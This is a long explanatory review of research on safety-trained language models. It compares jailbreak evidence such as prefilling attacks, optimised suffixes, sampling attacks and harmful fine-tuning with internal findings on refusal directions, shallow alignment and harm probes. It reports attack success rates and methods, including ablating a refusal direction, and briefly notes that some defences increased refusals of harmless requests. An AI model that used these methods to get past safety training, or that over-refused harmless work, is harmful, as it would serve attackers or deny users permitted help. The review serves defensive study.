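# How well behavioural tests of safety-trained language models predicted what was later found inside them

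## Two kinds of evidence about what safety training does

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into someone's house, and to avoid harmful conduct. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text. Researchers study its effects using two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what the model outputs across varied inputs, including when it refuses and when it complies. Anyone who can use the chatbot can collect it. Mechanistic evidence comes from measuring or altering the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely grant for the models they sell.

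Behavioural evidence usually came first. People noticed patterns in how refusals failed and guessed from them what training had done inside the model. Researchers looked inside only later. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. When a model's internals are closed, outsiders can only guess at them from its behaviour, so it matters how good such guesses have been.

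### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its computation, until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which has not been specifically trained to refuse anything.

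Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, trained to predict those preferences, to score the answers, while direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the comparisons. The result is an aligned model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the aligned model to none.

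Refusals are formulaic. The same aligned model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

### Counting the failures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of evaluated answers that are harmful. If 30 of 200 disguised requests draw harmful answers, the rate is 15%.

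The hard part of measuring a success rate is deciding what counts as a harmful answer. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any answer without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at the task, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. An answer that opens with "Sure!" and rambles about chemistry passes the loosest test but fails the strictest. Maple and colleagues score approval and practical help separately because some answers condemn an act and then explain how to do it.

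The results of behavioural tests also depend on who or what judges the answers. Reading thousands of answers by hand is laborious, so early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a successful jailbreak. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) still uses a phrase list to detect refusals, but adds a classifier of harmful content, because an answer without "I'm sorry" may be harmless or gibberish. Most recent studies use another language model, known as a judge, to classify the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automatic evaluators on the same human-labelled answers. On 330 answers that contained no outright refusal, a judge following the instructions of the JailbreakBench test set agreed with the human label 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7%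 of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks had been labelled that way by humans.

Errors of this kind inflate attack success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found the judges close to chance on answers produced under attack. The worst distortion came from an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps whatever the judge flags, so it collects the judge's mistakes. The sample was hard, though, because it included only answers that an earlier judge had flagged, rightly or wrongly, and so left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

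The MLCommons figures need similar care. In a human-labelled sample, its judges flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. If those rates held across the full run, the measured share of unsafe answers would be at least 37.9%. The benchmark reports 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without, so the labelled sample must have been harder to judge than the full run.

Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rarely flagged a safe answer but missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Judge error is unlikely to explain a jump from almost no harmful answers to more than half when both results come from the same judge and one try per request. A five-point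 gap between two papers that used different judges may well be noise.

### What there is to measure inside

The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands long. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds information from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and the result of a computation on the token's own list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to compute probabilities for the next token. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same.

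Each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it, so only the last tokens of the input can carry information about the whole request. In a chat model, these include a few fixed markers after the user's words that signal the start of the reply. Much of the research on refusal uses activations from these last tokens.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest instrument, the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about the label. Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that the model may not use this information. The probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the information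 affects the model's output. Probes even do fairly well on models with random weights. One check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If it still scores well, it has memorised its examples.

To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to interfere. The usual way starts by averaging the activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

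The result is a difference-in-means direction. Dividing it by its own length gives a direction of length one, *r̂*. Ablation removes from an activation *x* whatever part of it lies along that direction:

*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Steering adds the direction instead, *x′* = *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength.

In a two-dimensional example, two harmful prompts have activations (4, 7) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones have (1, 3) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so *r* = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8).

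| Prompt | Activation | Component along *r̂* | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 7) | 8 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Harmful B | (6, 3) | 6 | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Harmless C | (1, 3) | 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Harmless D | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) |

For prompt A, the component is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8, and ablation subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4). A probe with a threshold of 4.5 along this direction classifies all four prompts correctly. After ablation, A and C coincide, as do B and D, so no later layer could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Steering C with α = 1 gives (1, 3) + (3, 4) = (4, 7), which equals A. The numbers in this example were chosen to produce exact matches; in a real model, thousands of other dimensions would still differ.

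The example also shows a weakness of ablation. The harmless prompts average 2 along *r̂*, but ablation moves all four prompts to 0, where none of them started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this new position may not correspond to a meaningful state of the model, and reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation.

Arditi and colleagues computed such directions from 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and at each of the closing markers. They kept the direction that best turned refusal off when ablated and on when used for steering, with the least other effect on the model. This method let them control refusal in 13 open chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully accounts for refusal. It treats such interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof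 that the direction causes refusal in normal operation.

### Three levels of claim

"Safety training made the model refuse burglary questions" is a claim about outputs. A list of questions and the model's answers can settle it, but only for the questions on the list.

Token probabilities give more detail than the text a model prints. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 when asked plainly, and 0.6 when the question is reworded. A program that always picks the most likely token will print a refusal both times. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that would detect the difference: the logarithm of the total probability of refusal words as the first token, minus the logarithm of the probability of everything else. In this example, the score falls from 2.2 to 0.4. Such output-distribution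 evidence can show that a refusal has become fragile while the model still refuses, or where in an answer an aligned model departs from its base model. It doesn't show how the model arrived at the probabilities.

Claims about activations and weights are hard to establish from outputs because very different computations can produce the same text, including the same safe text. In the MLCommons benchmark, three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. The models may have detected the attacks, or they may have failed to decode the disguised requests and so produced nothing harmful. The judges may also have failed to decode the answers. Maple and colleagues say that their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

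### One failure, two causes

Suppose a user asks two models for a bedtime story in which a retired locksmith explains, step by step, how to open a neighbour's front door, and both write it.

In the first model, the activation at the end of the disguised request lies among those of ordinary story requests. The model does not refuse because it does not represent the request as harmful, which is a recognition failure. In the second model, a harmfulness probe gives as high a reading as it does for the blunt question about burglary, but the component along the refusal direction stays low and the model starts the story. This is an action failure, because the model represents the request as harmful and still does not refuse.

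Suppose two models comply with a harmful request framed as a story, but only the second represents the request as harmful in its activations. Transcripts of the two conversations would look the same, but the remedies differ. The first model needs to learn that stories can carry instructions. A monitor that detects harmfulness from activations could block the request to the second model today, but it wouldn't work on the first.

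Safety-trained models seem to fail both by not recognising harmful requests and by recognising them but not refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that some requests reworded with persuasion techniques registered as harmless inside the model. Under other attacks, the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal in some cases stayed high. Wang and colleagues found that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in languages other than English, which looks more like a failure of recognition. The two failures are not always easy to distinguish, since a weak harmfulness signal could count as either.

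### Four questions for each case

Whether behaviour anticipated mechanism has to be settled case by case, and four questions do most of the work.

1. What did researchers observe, and when? The date matters because people who know how a story ended tend to find the ending in its beginning.
2. What did they take the observation to show about the inside of the model? "Safety training is superficial" fits almost any later discovery, whereas "the model does not represent this request as harmful" can turn out false.
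3. What did later measurements or interventions find? A probe, an ablation and a comparison of token probabilities support claims of different strength.
4. Has that finding held up? An early guess may match an internal result that later work has since revised, and then the match is worth less than it first appeared.

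## Prefilled answers and the finding that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

A chat model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if someone else writes the first words of its answer. Researchers call this a prefilling attack. The text that the model continues does not show which words came from the model and which came from an attacker.

In 2023 and early 2024, several groups found attacks that depended on how the answer begins. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after safety training and found that the probabilities had changed mainly for the first few tokens of the answer. They called this shallow safety alignment.

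### Attacks on the opening of an answer

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described prompts that ask a chat model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. They attributed the prompts' success to a conflict between things the model had learned. It had learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and an instruction about how to begin looks harmless. It had also learned from pretraining that text that starts by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal. This explanation of how the model continues text was based only on its outputs.

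Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the idea in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program searches for a string of characters that, when appended to a harmful request, makes an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" as likely as possible. Because the search targets only the opening and not the complete answer, the attack can succeed only if the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening. Every success was therefore some evidence that it does.

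Huang, Gupta and colleagues needed no special input in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They asked for many answers to the same request while varying the settings that control how randomly the program picks tokens. If a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent answers opens some other way is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

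Prefilling writes the start of the model's answer directly, while these attacks use persuasion, search or luck to make the model write it. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues used prefilling on open models in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (2023). Anyone who runs an open model controls all the text it receives, including the start of its answer. Anthropic also let developers write the beginning of answers by its commercial model, Claude, to steer it. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion exploited prefilling in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024).

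Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had meanwhile compared the probabilities of base and aligned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024), and found that the differences faded as the answer went on. They wanted to know whether a base model needed fine-tuning to behave like an assistant or only a few examples in the prompt, and weren't studying safety.

### A refusal needs only its beginning

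Qi and colleagues first looked at the stock phrases that open refusals. Google's Gemma-7B was as formulaic as Llama-2-7B-Chat, beginning with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. They then gave such phrases to a base model to see what it would write next.

When the Llama-2-7B base model had to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers to the 330 requests in the HEx-PHI test set fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. With other refusal openings, the rate was between 5.4% and 16.4%. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with the most effective opening.

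This result arises because base models have seen many refusals in their training text, and a passage that begins with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse nearly every plain request just by raising the probability of a refusal opening and leaving everything else unchanged. In the extreme case, the probability of the first token of a harmful answer drops to 0 while the probability of the rest, given that token, stays at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, and the model looks safe until someone supplies the first token.

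To find out whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position *k* of an answer it is

*D*(*k*) = Σ *P*aligned(*v*) · ln [*P*aligned(*v*) / *P*base(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and on the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. If the two models make identical predictions, *D*(*k*) is 0. The invented example below uses a request about getting into a neighbour's house and a vocabulary of two words at each position.

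| Position | Next word | Aligned model | Base model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" (as in "I cannot") | 0.95 | 0.10 | +2.14 |
| 1 | "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| 10 | "lock" | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.052 |
| 10 | "door" | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.047 |

The divergence falls from 1.99 at position 1 to 0.005 at position 10, so safety training has changed how this model starts an answer, with little effect on how it continues.

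Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had given to the 330 requests, gave the same text to the base and the aligned model, and measured how much their predictions diverged at each token. The divergence at the tenth token therefore shows how much safety training changed the model's prediction when the first nine tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

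They then used the same harmful answers as an attack, prefilling the start of each one and letting the aligned Llama model finish it. The attack's success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10 and 56.1% with 20, but only 57.0% with 40.

The aligned model gave harmful answers more often as the prefill got longer, but the rate then levelled off. Even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, it gave fewer harmful answers than the base model did with no prefill (68.6%). Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the judge rated answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful. Still, safety training seems to have changed more than the first few tokens, leaving some resistance further into the answer.

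### Two attempts to change the pattern

If shallow alignment causes these weaknesses, deeper alignment should reduce them. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the cases, the model learned to refuse from the start, as in usual safety training. In the other half, the text began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched to the refusal. These examples were useful partly because people don't write this way, so ordinary training data contain no such text. The training also included harmless requests, answered as the original model would answer them, to keep the model useful.

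| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, as intended, and lost little general quality. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefilling rows are the least surprising, because the new examples covered that situation. The other rows are more informative, since the training included neither suffixes nor unusual sampling. The suffix attack still succeeded about half as often as before on the HEx-PHI requests, so it probably exploits something besides a shallow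 refusal.

The second experiment tested fine-tuning, a later round of training that can remove a model's refusals (covered in its own section below). Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also measured the loss and gradient at each token position. The loss, which is high when the model finds a training token improbable, was highest over the first few tokens. The gradient, which determines how far an update moves the weights, was also largest there. This follows from the shortcut, because an aligned model gives very little probability to the compliant openings in harmful training data. Its predictions for those first tokens therefore changed more than any others.

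That suggested a defence: let the model learn from new data, but hold its first few predictions in place. The method multiplies the gradient at each position by a weight,

*w* = 2 / (1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the probability the model now gives to the training token, divided by the probability the original aligned model gave it. At the start of fine-tuning, *r* is 1 and so is *w*. As the model drifts towards the new data, *r* grows and *w* shrinks, and β sets how quickly. Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 from there on. When a token has become ten times as likely as before, the weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the second to fifth, and 0.89 later. Learning all but stops near the beginning of the answer and continues almost normally after it.

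With this constraint, the same kind of harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate to 4.6% in Llama, compared with 88.9% without it, and to 1.9% in Gemma, compared with 81.6%. The constrained models still learned ordinary tasks. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama scored 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without it, and the constraint reduced its rate of harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2%.

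This experiment is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the divergence curve alone. It shows that keeping the refusal opening is enough to maintain a refusal, but not that the rest of the answer is unchanged. The test requests had no prefilled answer, and a model that keeps its refusal opening will refuse such requests even if its later predictions have changed.

### What the attacks had anticipated

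By early 2024, the attacks had correctly led researchers to the start of the answer. It was the only thing that linked suffixes tuned solely to produce an affirmative opening, random samples that happened to comply, and prompts that supplied the answer's first few words. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had also given roughly the right explanation, that once a model begins to agree, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how texts continue.

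How specific was the guess, though? Before June 2024, at least three accounts fitted the success of prefilling:

- Safety training had never changed the model's predictions for later tokens.
- It had changed them, but too weakly to outweigh a compliant opening.
- A compliant opening altered how the model represented the request, so that it no longer registered as harmful.

All three accounts lead to the same transcript. The divergence curve shows that the aligned model's later predictions are close to the base model's, which rules out a large change at those positions. It doesn't distinguish the third account from the first, because a model that had stopped registering harm would also go back to predicting like its base model. Only by examining activations can researchers distinguish the two, and later work of this kind found that signs of harm persist inside the model while it complies.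 Like other evidence from output distributions, the curve shows where in the answer the change occurs, but not where in the network.

The two curves in the 2024 paper also can't confirm each other in the way that a prediction and a later test can. They come from the same paper, the same models and the same harmful answers. Suppose the divergence were exactly zero at every position after the tenth. The aligned model would then continue a ten-token opening exactly as the base model does, and prefilling ten tokens would have to succeed as often as it does on the base model. A low curve practically guarantees that prefilling works. (The reverse doesn't hold. An aligned model might finish the harmful answer in a style quite unlike that of its base model, and the divergence would be high.)

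The attacks of 2023 and early 2024 and the token comparison by Lin and colleagues came before the paper, so they deserve the credit for anticipating its result. The token comparison, which had already found the fading difference outside safety, came closest, but it wasn't behavioural evidence in the strict sense. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had also proposed that alignment changes a model only superficially, mostly in the format of its answers, but that claim was broad enough to fit many other findings. Qi and colleagues cite the attacks as what needs explaining, and they knew to look at the first tokens because the attacks worked there.

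Later tests on other models show how rough the behavioural evidence is. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, prefilled six tokens on nine open models. On the AdvBench requests, with a language model as judge, the attack's success rate ranged from 17.7% for Llama-2-13B to 95.4% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.9% with that judge but 73.1% when success was measured with a list of refusal phrases. Any inference from these numbers about how deep a model's safety training went therefore depends on the choice of judge.

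In the same study, Xue and colleagues tried something similar to the repair by fine-tuning, but they put worked examples into the prompt and left the weights unchanged. With examples of plain refusals, the success rate of prefilling on Vicuna-13B fell only from 91.3% to 86.0%. With examples that begin by complying and then switch to a refusal with "however", it fell to 6.3%. The model could evidently break off a harmful answer once it had seen examples of doing so. On SorryBench, a broader set of requests, the same examples lowered the rate only from 64.4% to 53.6%, and they made most of the models refuse more harmless requests.

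### Why training would stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues offered an explanation based on training data. The example answers written for supervised fine-tuning don't give three sentences of burglary instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for answers it produces itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. Neither method gives the model much training in stopping partway through a harmful answer.

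Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, instead attribute the concentration of changes in the first few tokens to the training procedure itself. They argue that early tokens receive strong gradients because they depend on little preceding text, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. They think this happens with any method that trains a model token by token.

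There are reasons to doubt that this account holds in general. Pretraining also works token by token, and models still learn to predict the thousandth word of a document well. During supervised training, the model is given the correct preceding tokens, and each later token adds its own loss term. The later terms also send gradient back through the early positions, but that gradient improves the later predictions, so it gives no reason for the early predictions to change more.

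The repair is a further difficulty for the claim that the training procedure gives later positions too little signal. If that were so, a change of data shouldn't have been enough, but the repair used the ordinary loss and only 256 examples, and it changed the later predictions a great deal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues repeated it in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the conference version of their paper, and got a similar result. Prefilling success on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and success of the suffix attack fell from 51.0% to 1.6%, though the 51.0% figure has a standard deviation of 42.9 points.

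Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. After "I cannot help with", a base model can already predict most of the refusal that follows, so training on those later words teaches it little. The only thing it would not have predicted is that the answer starts with a refusal.

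The formal version assumes that, after some point in the answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, for any ε however small. The gradient of the model's next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* caps how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores, so training on late tokens would barely change the weights. For example, if the base model gives the next token a probability of 0.99, ε is 0.01 and the gradient limit is about 0.14*C*.

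Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 256 requests from the repair experiment, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text and present the data as support for a "soft" version of their assumption. At 0.5 the formula gives √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so the limit is *C*, and the theorem no longer implies that late gradients are small.

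A weaker form of the argument still holds. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. If *p* is 0.1 for the first word of a refusal and 0.5 for the tenth, the push drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Training would then act more strongly on the opening, but it would still act on later words. The bound also applies only at the start of training, before any weights have changed.

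For supervised fine-tuning, this theory also does not fully explain the curve, because the predictable late tokens are those of refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers. The simpler explanation is that the training data contained no harmful answers. Direct preference optimisation does train on harmful answers, as examples to avoid, so there the argument from predictability applies to both refusals and harmful answers.

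The consistency theory is supported by a new prediction. If models tend to continue whatever is under way, a harmful passage should be able to take over anywhere in an answer, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages at random points in refusals and let the models continue. The models could switch to a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal. A model protected only at the start of its answers would also be vulnerable to this, but "a few tokens deep" doesn't quite describe a problem that can arise so late. The theory also fits the success of the repair, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected text and so gives the model plenty to learn from. It is close to what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had proposed in 2023 after observing model outputs.

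The missing data and the predictable tokens don't make shallow safety training inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that training on preference pairs ordered from easy to hard extends the effects of safety training past the first few tokens. The method keeps the standard loss, so if the result holds, how deep safety training goes depends partly on the order of the examples.

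### Newer models, and models that reason about safety first

In Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model than those in the 2024 paper, the divergence still declines. Bach and colleagues put it at about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 some twenty tokens in. The later figure is not small, since with natural logarithms a divergence of 0.5 results when one of two possible words goes from a probability of 0.5 to 0.95. Shallow alignment in this model means less change later in the answer, and the change that remains could matter.

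Some of that change is unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful requests with a compliant opening, the count fell from about 45 at the first positions to 35 from the fifteenth on. With harmless requests it also fell, from 30 to 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting. Bach and colleagues take them as a sign of unfinished safety training, but any two models with different probabilities will have such tokens, because each model's probabilities must add up to 1. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the aligned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

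Their most telling experiment penalised those tokens while the model was writing, in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred them. Prefilling four tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 47.5%. The penalty exaggerates whatever safety training did to each prediction, so it could have helped with the later tokens only if training had already had some useful effect on them. The aligned model therefore probably does lean towards safety deep into an answer, but too weakly to stop the attack. This result calls for some caution because the penalty pushed the divergence up to between 6 and 10, far from anything that training produced, and an incoherent answer would also count as safe.

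Newer training methods have the model write out an assessment of the request before it answers. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They reward these models for identifying harmful intent, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, and making the two agree. They report that the trained model's divergence from the original stays high across the whole response on safety data, the opposite of the 2024 pattern, and stays low on general data. However, they describe the curve without giving values and don't say whose responses they scored. If the trained model wrote them, the high divergence could partly reflect a new habit of writing safety assessments. Their baseline is also a finished reasoning model rather than one fresh from pretraining.

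In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write three things in order: an assessment of what the user wants, a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and the reply. They compare each trained model with a copy without this training that is given the same instructions. The two models diverge throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision. Once the decision is written, the difference fades and they write much the same reply. The effect of training is therefore no longer concentrated in the first few tokens of the output, but it still comes mainly before the reply.

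Ma and colleagues also overwrote the model's one-word decision, and replies became safer or less safe depending on the word they put in. When they forced a refusal, even the untrained copy replied safely every time, just as an apology had made a base model safe in 2024. They argue that their format removes the single weak point that shallow alignment creates, and they report that training also made the reply itself more resistant. But if changing one word can still make replies less safe, an attacker who can prefill the model's output would know which word to insert.

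## What prefilling did not reveal: the model still registers harm

In 2025, several groups examined activations in models that were complying with harmful requests and found plenty of information about harm. The transcript of a model continuing a harmful answer doesn't reveal this. Both the transcript and the token probabilities that Qi and colleagues measured in 2024 are consistent with a model that no longer registers the harm. It took different experiments to show that the information in the activations affects the output.

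### Detecting harm 500 tokens into an answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills than earlier studies had. They fine-tuned a GPT model to give harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then prefilled other models with the first part of these answers. With 25 prefilled tokens, refusal rates on the AdvBench requests fell from about 100% to below 10%, even in newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing with longer prefills than the other models did, but with 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time.

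Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of harm in the activations partway through an answer. They inserted the assistant header, the fixed template tokens that signal the start of a reply, into answers at intervals of 25 tokens and trained a linear probe on the activation at one of the inserted tokens. The probe separated harmful from benign continuations with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Two thirds of the examples were benign, so a probe that always predicted "benign" would have scored 67%. A probe on the last token of the answer itself did consistently worse.

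The table shows how often the chat model Gemma-2-9B-it refused after 500 prefilled tokens, or how often a detector flagged the text.

| Set-up | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Model trained to refuse partway through an answer | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Unmodified model, header re-inserted | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Unmodified model, asked whether its answer was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% |
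| Probe on the re-inserted header | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian) | 99.6% | 95.6% |

The model in the second row had the deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed. Some of what it learned carried over to positions well beyond the 100 tokens this training covered.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the signal in the template tokens to shallow safety training. In their explanation, models repeatedly learn to refuse at the start of a reply, directly after the header, so the header tokens come to collect evidence of harm from everything before them and trigger a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues inserted other tokens, those from the header gave a much clearer signal than a plain newline, and the word "assistant" alone did very well. This fits the explanation but doesn't test the part about training. If the explanation is right, the same probe should do worse on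 a base model, which never learned to refuse after a header.

### What the probe could have picked up

By the 500th token, the context contains 500 tokens of harmful text. Granite Guardian, which receives only the text and not Gemma's activations, still flagged 99.6% of the AdvBench cases. The probe's accuracy may therefore show only that the text is recognisably harmful and that Gemma's activations summarise it, as one would expect of any competent language model. The comparison between tokens is slightly more informative. The last token of the answer can draw on the same text as the header, so the better result at the header means that the model combines information there, although the result could still be a summary of the topic.

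Another problem is that a probe could score well by recognising one model's writing style. According to the paper's appendix, all the harmful answers in the training data came from a single jailbroken GPT model, while the benign ones came from two public collections. The prefill tests don't rule this out, because those answers also came from a jailbroken GPT model. The results on jailbreak prompts are better evidence, because Gemma wrote that harmful text itself, so the GPT model's style can't fully explain them. The probe reduced the success rate across four attacks from over 50% to 2%, and it flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest test set.

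Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses what the probe detects. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) gives an example of information that a model doesn't use. Nakamura compared the activations of chat models with those of their base models on harmful requests to find the directions along which they differed most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the most prominent direction lowered the refusal rate from 97% to 84%, but ablating the second most prominent had no measurable effect, with the rate at 99%.

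Zhang and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The probe on the header flagged nearly every harmful answer, but re-inserting the header was much less effective at making the model refuse.

### Restarting the reply

Re-inserting the header raises Gemma's refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.4% to 90.8%, even though the request, the 500 tokens of harmful text and the weights all stay the same. A harmful prefill therefore doesn't destroy the model's ability to refuse the request.

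It is less clear what happens before the header arrives. The header opens what looks like a new reply, and the model can then respond to the whole conversation, including 500 tokens of new evidence. Two findings suggest that the signal may have been weak until then. The probe performed worse on the last token of the answer, from which the model predicts the next token. In the one prompt examined more closely, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful continuation and became strongly active at the inserted header. (Zhang and colleagues identified these features with a tool trained on the base version of Gemma, so the match with the chat version is imperfect.) The information stays available in the context, but perhaps little of it affects the next prediction until something restarts the reply.

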